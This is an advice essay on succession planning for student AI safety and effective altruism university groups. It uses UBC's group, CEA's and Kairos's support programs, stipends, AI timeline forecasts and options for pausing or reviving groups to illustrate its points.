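A short list of contacts can save a new leader weeks. UBC's organizers, for example, got their best publicity from department newsletters, and most of the staff who ran them were happy to help. Someone also has to be able to book rooms, and University of Rochester's *Leadership Transitions* reminds new officers to update the club's contact in the university's booking system. Yale's EA group keeps templates for recurring projects in Asana, a task-management program, and *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* reports that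 the templates save a lot of time.

Records of failures need enough detail for a successor to judge whether to try again. UBC's group twice tried to get students in its intro program to do short research projects. The first attempt was optional and fell during a holiday, and nobody completed a project. The second took place the week before final exams, without mentors, and two people came. A successor who knew only that both attempts had failed might give up on projects, even though the timing may have been the problem.

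Lucy and Josh recommend that every team member fully document their role before the end of the academic year. The University of South Carolina instead advises officers to make monthly notes on what they did and whom they worked with. Monthly notes seem better because few students want to reconstruct a year's work during exams, and because the notes still help if an organizer leaves without warning.

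*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* lists some warning signs of bad succession planning:

- Only individual leaders have key information.
- The group puts its current activities ahead of documentation.
- Students who want to join the leadership can't find out how to apply without asking someone.

Türker's experience suggests that members may also keep taking their problems to the old leader after the successor has taken charge. A leader could check for all of this by taking two weeks off in the middle of the handover and seeing what work stops.

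### What documents can't pass on

Some of what a leader knows comes from experience, and *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* acknowledges that explaining it to a successor wouldn't be useful. An organizer can write down that facilitators should bring quiet participants into the discussion, but it is much harder to explain in writing how to tell whether someone is bored, lost or just shy. For this reason, *The Short Timelines Strategy* recommends gradually giving successors more responsibility.

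Contacts are also more useful to new leaders who have been introduced to them. oikos International asks outgoing leaders to introduce their successors to important partners, hold two or three joint meetings of the old and new teams, and stay available as mentors for two or three months.

Good records can do harm if the successor treats them as instructions, much as Oxford's reluctant leader did with the previous year's plan. Azevedo considers it a handover failure to ignore the successor's ideas, because doing so leaves the successor frustrated and less motivated.

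It would help to record why the group chose each program as well as how to run it. UBC's group, for example, chose a drop-in policy reading group because it had nobody to lead a full governance course. A successor who knows this can start the course once the group has facilitators. Otherwise, they might assume the founders preferred a reading group, although Lucy and Josh recommend a program that asks for more commitment.

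### How UBC's group outlasted its founders

As final-year students, Lucy and Josh had very little time to prepare a handover. After a workshop in May 2024, they decided to start UBC's group, and they launched it that autumn. Under Azevedo's rule, they should have begun planning their succession before the group held its first event.

They did grow the team from four people to 12 in the first academic year. Other organizers also ran individual programs during Lucy's fellowship, so several people had experience of running something before both founders left. Lucy and Josh regret not holding a social for the leadership at the end of the year to celebrate the handover. It could also have made clear who was now in charge.

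They wrote that they were leaving the group to "capable successors" but didn't name them, and nobody seems to have publicly identified the new lead organizer. The successors planned to add a project to each course, map the skills that outside programs such as SPAR require, and hold monthly dinners with people who work on AI safety in Vancouver.

The group was still active in the year after the founders left. It launched a technical paper reading group on September 24, 2025, with Britton Helfert as co-host, and UBC AI Safety's *F2025* (2025) lists 15 attendees. Participants spent part of the first session planning later ones. The reading group held at least three sessions, the third on how to evaluate AI systems for safety, according to UBC AI Safety.

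The policy reading group also continued, and began inviting faculty members as well as students. UBC AI Safety's *Grok's Failures and Regulating AI-Generated Harm* lists 14 attendees for an early 2026 session about a chatbot that had produced sexual images of real people without their consent. UBC AI Safety's *Shaping & Diffusing AI Norms* lists 11 for a session on how ideas about AI safety spread between institutions. The policy group averaged about five attendees under the founders.

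The new organizers seem to have kept the program going and perhaps improved it, although two sessions are too few for a reliable average and the counts on the event pages may include people who registered but didn't attend. Opening the program to faculty was a sensible change, since the founders had found professors hard to reach. But these events all took place within a year of the founders' departure, so they don't show whether the new organizers can pass the harder test of finding their own successors.

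## Getting outside help and deciding whether the group should continue

A mentor or a grant can make a handover easier, but the group still needs a student who wants to lead. AI safety groups get most of their outside help from Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, and EA groups get it from CEA's OSP.

### What the programs offer

According to CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, organizers who joined the program for fall 2026 could expect at least three one-hour calls with an experienced mentor, help with planning the term and four optional workshops. New organizers also got a sample plan for their first term and training in how to run an intro fellowship.

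Pathfinder provides mentorship and funding. When Kairos launched it in 2025, each group got an initial $500 and could get more once an organizer and a mentor had drafted a budget. Experienced organizers can apply for funding without mentorship.

These kinds of help suit different handover problems:

| Help | Problem it can address | What the group still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | The leader starts too late or overrates a candidate's interest | Find candidates and ask them |
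| Money | The new leader can't pay for the autumn program | Give the successor access to the budget |
| Workshops | The successor has never run an intro fellowship | Let the successor practise on campus |
| Templates | The leader forgets to pass on accounts or contacts | Fill them in and keep them current |

A mentor is probably the most useful outside help, because a mentor can ask in September who will lead next year. CEA also has templates, both written by Azevedo, for a succession meeting and for training new organizers. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) still described the training template as a beta version.

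Groups with no legal entity of their own spend Kairos's money using a card with a spending limit from BERI, a nonprofit that handles administration for other projects. This should make a handover simpler than if the money were in a graduating student's bank account.

A group has to choose its next leader early to get help for the autumn, because a successor who agrees to lead in September will have missed the deadlines for both OSP and Pathfinder. Applications for OSP's fall 2026 round closed on June 14, and Pathfinder's closed on July 28 (Ogar, 2026, *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*).

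### CEA's changing programs

CEA has reorganized its university programs several times, partly because it struggled to work out what organizers needed. In 2022 it ended its program for established groups at "focus universities", leading universities that included Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. The head of its groups team explained that CEA had tried to serve new student groups, established student groups, and city and national groups all at once. Its weekly remote management calls had helped less than it hoped, and many projects took a term or more to show results. CEA also worried that it was discouraging others from trying new approaches by seeming to own the field.

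In January 2022, full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's services 4.2 out of 7 on average, against 5.1 for help from others. Organizers of less established groups rated both higher, at 4.8 and 5.4, which CEA took as a sign that outside support can do more for groups at an earlier stage. If so, a group with an inexperienced new leader may also benefit more from it than one whose leader has two years' experience.

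CEA kept its accelerator for new groups, which worked with 63 groups in fall 2022, but merged it into OSP in late 2023 to reduce overhead. In July 2024, CEA started a pilot that gave extra help to EA groups at ten universities, including Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Oxford. Their organizers got mentors before term began, a planning retreat in August and a November workshop on keeping students involved after the intro fellowship.

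### Whether the pilot improved succession

CEA wanted at least seven of the ten groups in this pilot to have strong succession plans for 2025–26, including incoming organizers who were excited about the job (CEA Groups Team, Joris and colleagues, 2024, *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*). It also wanted each group to have a documented handover process by 2026–27. CEA doesn't appear to have published whether it met the target of seven.

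The published results are mostly about size. Intro fellowship applications averaged 32 per group in fall 2024, up from 14 a year earlier, although CEA lacked full figures for the earlier year and two of the groups had started from zero. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 235 people completed intro fellowships at pilot groups in 2025, up from 113 in 2024. The number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84.

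Some of this growth may come from additional groups, because CEA increased the number it supported in 2025. Groups in its lighter program grew much less, from about 650 graduates to about 700. The extra help may explain the difference, but CEA chose the pilot groups based on their universities, and a group that has almost collapsed is easier to double. The count of highly engaged members is also unreliable. In its review of the accelerator's fall 2022 round, CEA was "quite skeptical" of this measure because organizers interpret it differently and probably overestimate it.

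The averages also don't show what happened to individual groups. Penn's EA group was one of the ten that CEA listed in October 2024, but Hazem, then a first-year student, wrote in *Help revive EA at UPenn* that it had been inactive since that spring. CEA says it revived several pilot groups in 2025, including Stanford's. That is a good result, but a revived group has only just found a leader and may have to replace them in a year or two.

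Organizers like the programs, but their ratings don't measure whether their groups last. CEA's *Program Manager, Global Groups* reports that OSP reached 223 organizers in 50 countries in 2025, and that they rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.9 out of 10. In fall 2022, 94% of the accelerator organizers who answered a question about holding another intro fellowship said they would, but only 54 of about 112 answered, and they were describing their plans.

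Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. In fall 2024, CEA accepted 66 of the 85 groups that applied to OSP. It could compare what share of those 66 and of the other 19 still run an intro fellowship under a different lead organizer. The comparison would probably make OSP look more effective than it is, since CEA presumably turned down weaker groups, but it would at least measure survival. CEA's leaders acknowledge in *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026) that they need to evaluate their work better, and CEA hired a director in January 2026 to lead that effort.

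### Who gets paid

Few undergraduates can now expect to be paid for leading a group. In fall 2022 CEA gave stipends to 104 of the roughly 112 organizers in its accelerator. It stopped guaranteeing stipends when it merged the accelerator into OSP, because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere. OSP now includes no stipend. Open Philanthropy used to pay both students and non-students to run groups. Pathfinder, which replaced that program for AI safety groups, lets only graduate students apply for a stipend.

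Nobody seems to have studied whether pay changes who becomes lead organizer, and the participation figures can't be used to tell. OSP accepted 97 organizers in fall 2024 without stipends, close to the 112 the accelerator had with stipends, but OSP also takes established groups, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The accelerator had also shrunk to 42 organizers by spring 2023, when CEA was still paying most of them.

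Pay probably matters most to students who would otherwise need a job. A group that asks for ten unpaid hours a week will tend to choose its leaders from students who don't need paid work. But a stipend could attract someone who wants the money more than the role. Current leaders should tell undergraduate candidates early that the job is unpaid. Before agreeing to lead, graduate students should find out from Kairos whether they can get a stipend.

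### What Kairos plans to do next

CEA tested support for AI safety groups, hired someone to develop it, and spun the project off as Kairos in August 2024. In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its university funding program and handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos, which it thought could give organizers more active support. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since given Kairos $50 million for two years. Student groups will get only part of this because Kairos also runs SPAR, career workshops and several newer projects.

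Kairos plans residencies, in which organizers learn from other groups and help them. It also wants to fund regional organizers who each support several groups. A regional organizer would still be there after the student organizers graduated, so they could keep a spare copy of the passwords, get to know the second-year members, and notice in March that nobody has agreed to lead in the autumn. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative already gives the Harvard and MIT groups this kind of continuity.

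These are still plans. When Kairos announced the funding, it was only starting to hire staff for them, and it had already grown from three to 12 people since January. One reader worried that it was taking on too much at once.

Groups also can't count on any particular form of help continuing. In December 2024, CEA's Uni Groups Team announced in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* (2024) that it would not run its usual winter retreat or summer internship, although it considered both relatively valuable. A group that relies on a mentor for succession reminders should also put the dates in its own calendar.

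### Whether a capable organizer should stay

Even with outside help, running a group takes time that an organizer could spend on their own career. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* argues for keeping groups running even if very capable AI may arrive soon, because new students come every year, AI could take longer than expected, and finding a successor is much easier than restarting a group that has shut down. Someone who had started an AI safety club in college replied that they regretted much of the time they had spent doing so. They thought they had achieved significantly more through direct work and wished they had started building skills for it sooner.

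The founder's regret deserves some weight, but starting a club takes more time than keeping a reading group going, and the founder's direct work went well. A student who doesn't yet know whether they are good at research has less to give up. *The Short Timelines Strategy* recommends that organizers in this position seriously consider whether they could become useful researchers within two or three years.

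The trade-off is also smaller for students who don't want to be researchers. In 2026 Kairos argued that AI safety had a greater shortage of generalists, such as people who can run projects, than of researchers. Leading a student group is good practice for that kind of work. A CEA director says hiring managers often ask her to recommend organizers. Both organizations want more students to organize, so they have a reason to make these claims, but Kairos is hiring generalists itself, at base salaries starting at $105,000.

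Much depends on how soon AI could do the work these students are training for, and forecasters disagree widely. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

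These forecasts concern different milestones, but they imply very different consequences of closing a group in 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, few of the students the group would have recruited could have become researchers in time to matter. If Erdil is right, the group could miss about 13 autumn intakes. An organizer who is unsure should look for a version of the group that takes little time now and can grow again later.

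### When leaders leave early

The standard timetable counts back from graduation, so it fails when a leader drops out or takes a full-time job before graduating. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants, roughly the top 30% of Pathfinder organizers, start doing useful work within five to nine months. The estimate is imprecise and based on Kairos's observations of their recent behavior, but these are the organizers a group would most like to keep.

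In the earlier example, the leader hands over in January 2028 and graduates that June. If the successor joins Pathfinder on taking over and moves at this pace, they could be ready for direct work between June and October. They might then leave just before or during the autumn intake, after the old leader has left campus. Some students will do useful work alongside their degrees and stay, but the group can't know in advance which ones.

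It is safer to assume the leader could leave at any time. The group should have a deputy from the day a new leader takes over, with every login and a program of their own to run. As with having two possible successors, this protects the group well only if the leader and deputy don't leave for the same reason.

In practice, the leader and deputy might both leave at once. Kairos thinks people are moving faster mainly because they feel more urgency, and news that persuades the leader to leave may well persuade the deputy too. At least one of them should be someone who firmly intends to finish their degree. Leaders could also tell their deputies when they apply for full-time work, instead of waiting for an offer, and ask employers for a start date after term ends.

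### When nobody wants to take over

If no suitable person has agreed to lead by the start of the leader's last term, the leader should choose one of the remaining options while there is still time to carry it out. Pressing a reluctant friend into the job, which is roughly how Oxford got its leader, is usually worse than running a smaller group.

CEA advises organizers who may not have time for an intro fellowship to skip OSP and run something like a book club. An AI safety group could keep a weekly paper reading group and drop its talks and large events. *The Short Timelines Strategy* suggests reading papers the organizer already wanted to read, so the group takes little extra time. A small program can also grow. The groups at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley all started by reading papers together, according to Chin and Rodskog (2026) in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential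 founders*. But beginners may find research papers hard to follow, and one of them could be the next leader, so the group should try to run at least one introductory discussion group each autumn.

Other groups may be able to lend some time. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Chin and Rodskog lead, offers to do some of the organizing at particularly promising new groups, with its own team or outside volunteers. An existing group could ask the initiative for the same help. The EA group on campus might help with rooms and publicity, and a nearby AI safety group might let students join its intro fellowship. Visiting organizers could keep a group running for one autumn, but they have their own degrees and clubs, so the group should spend that term looking for a successor.

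If nobody wants to run even a reading group, the leader should pause the group openly by telling the members, the funder and the university, and leave the accounts with somebody who will be easy to reach in two years, such as a professor. How the group can restart depends on the university's rules. A group that disbands at UW-Whitewater loses the benefits of official recognition, but the university keeps a copy of its constitution and allows it to re-form. Case Western Reserve University's *Revive an Inactive Group* requires a formal request and fresh approval, and warns that this takes time, so students who want to restart a group there in September should probably apply in the spring.

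The Python Software Foundation's *Reviving a Dormant Community*, a guide for programmers' groups, suggests finding out when the last event took place, why events stopped, what accounts exist and whether the new organizers can get into them. The departing leader can answer all of this on one page, which might save a stranger weeks of searching.

Openly pausing a group can be better than leaving it listed while it is inactive. A student who wants to start an AI safety club may give up after finding that one already exists, much as CEA feared it had discouraged others. The Seeding Initiative also concentrates on universities without a group, so it could overlook a campus where an inactive club is still listed.

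Restarting a group later seems harder than finding a successor. Hazem and galchen2 began to restart Penn's AI safety group only after the Seeding Initiative encouraged them. Hazem had also tried and failed to find students to start EA groups at Drexel, Haverford, Bryn Mawr and Swarthmore. CEA revived Stanford's EA group, but few campuses get that much attention.

The Seeding Initiative is trying to make new groups less dependent on luck. Since July 2026, Chin and Rodskog have been searching social media, online communities and their own contacts for students who could start a group at the many top US universities without one. In a 20-minute call, they check whether a student cares about AI safety, knows enough about it, takes initiative and has the time. They then help promising students find co-founders, plan the group and apply to Pathfinder. They started with US universities but also accept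 referrals from other countries.

A leader who pauses a group could send them its records and, with permission, the names of younger members who might lead it one day. The list should include anyone who turned the job down because they were too busy, since they may have more time a year later.
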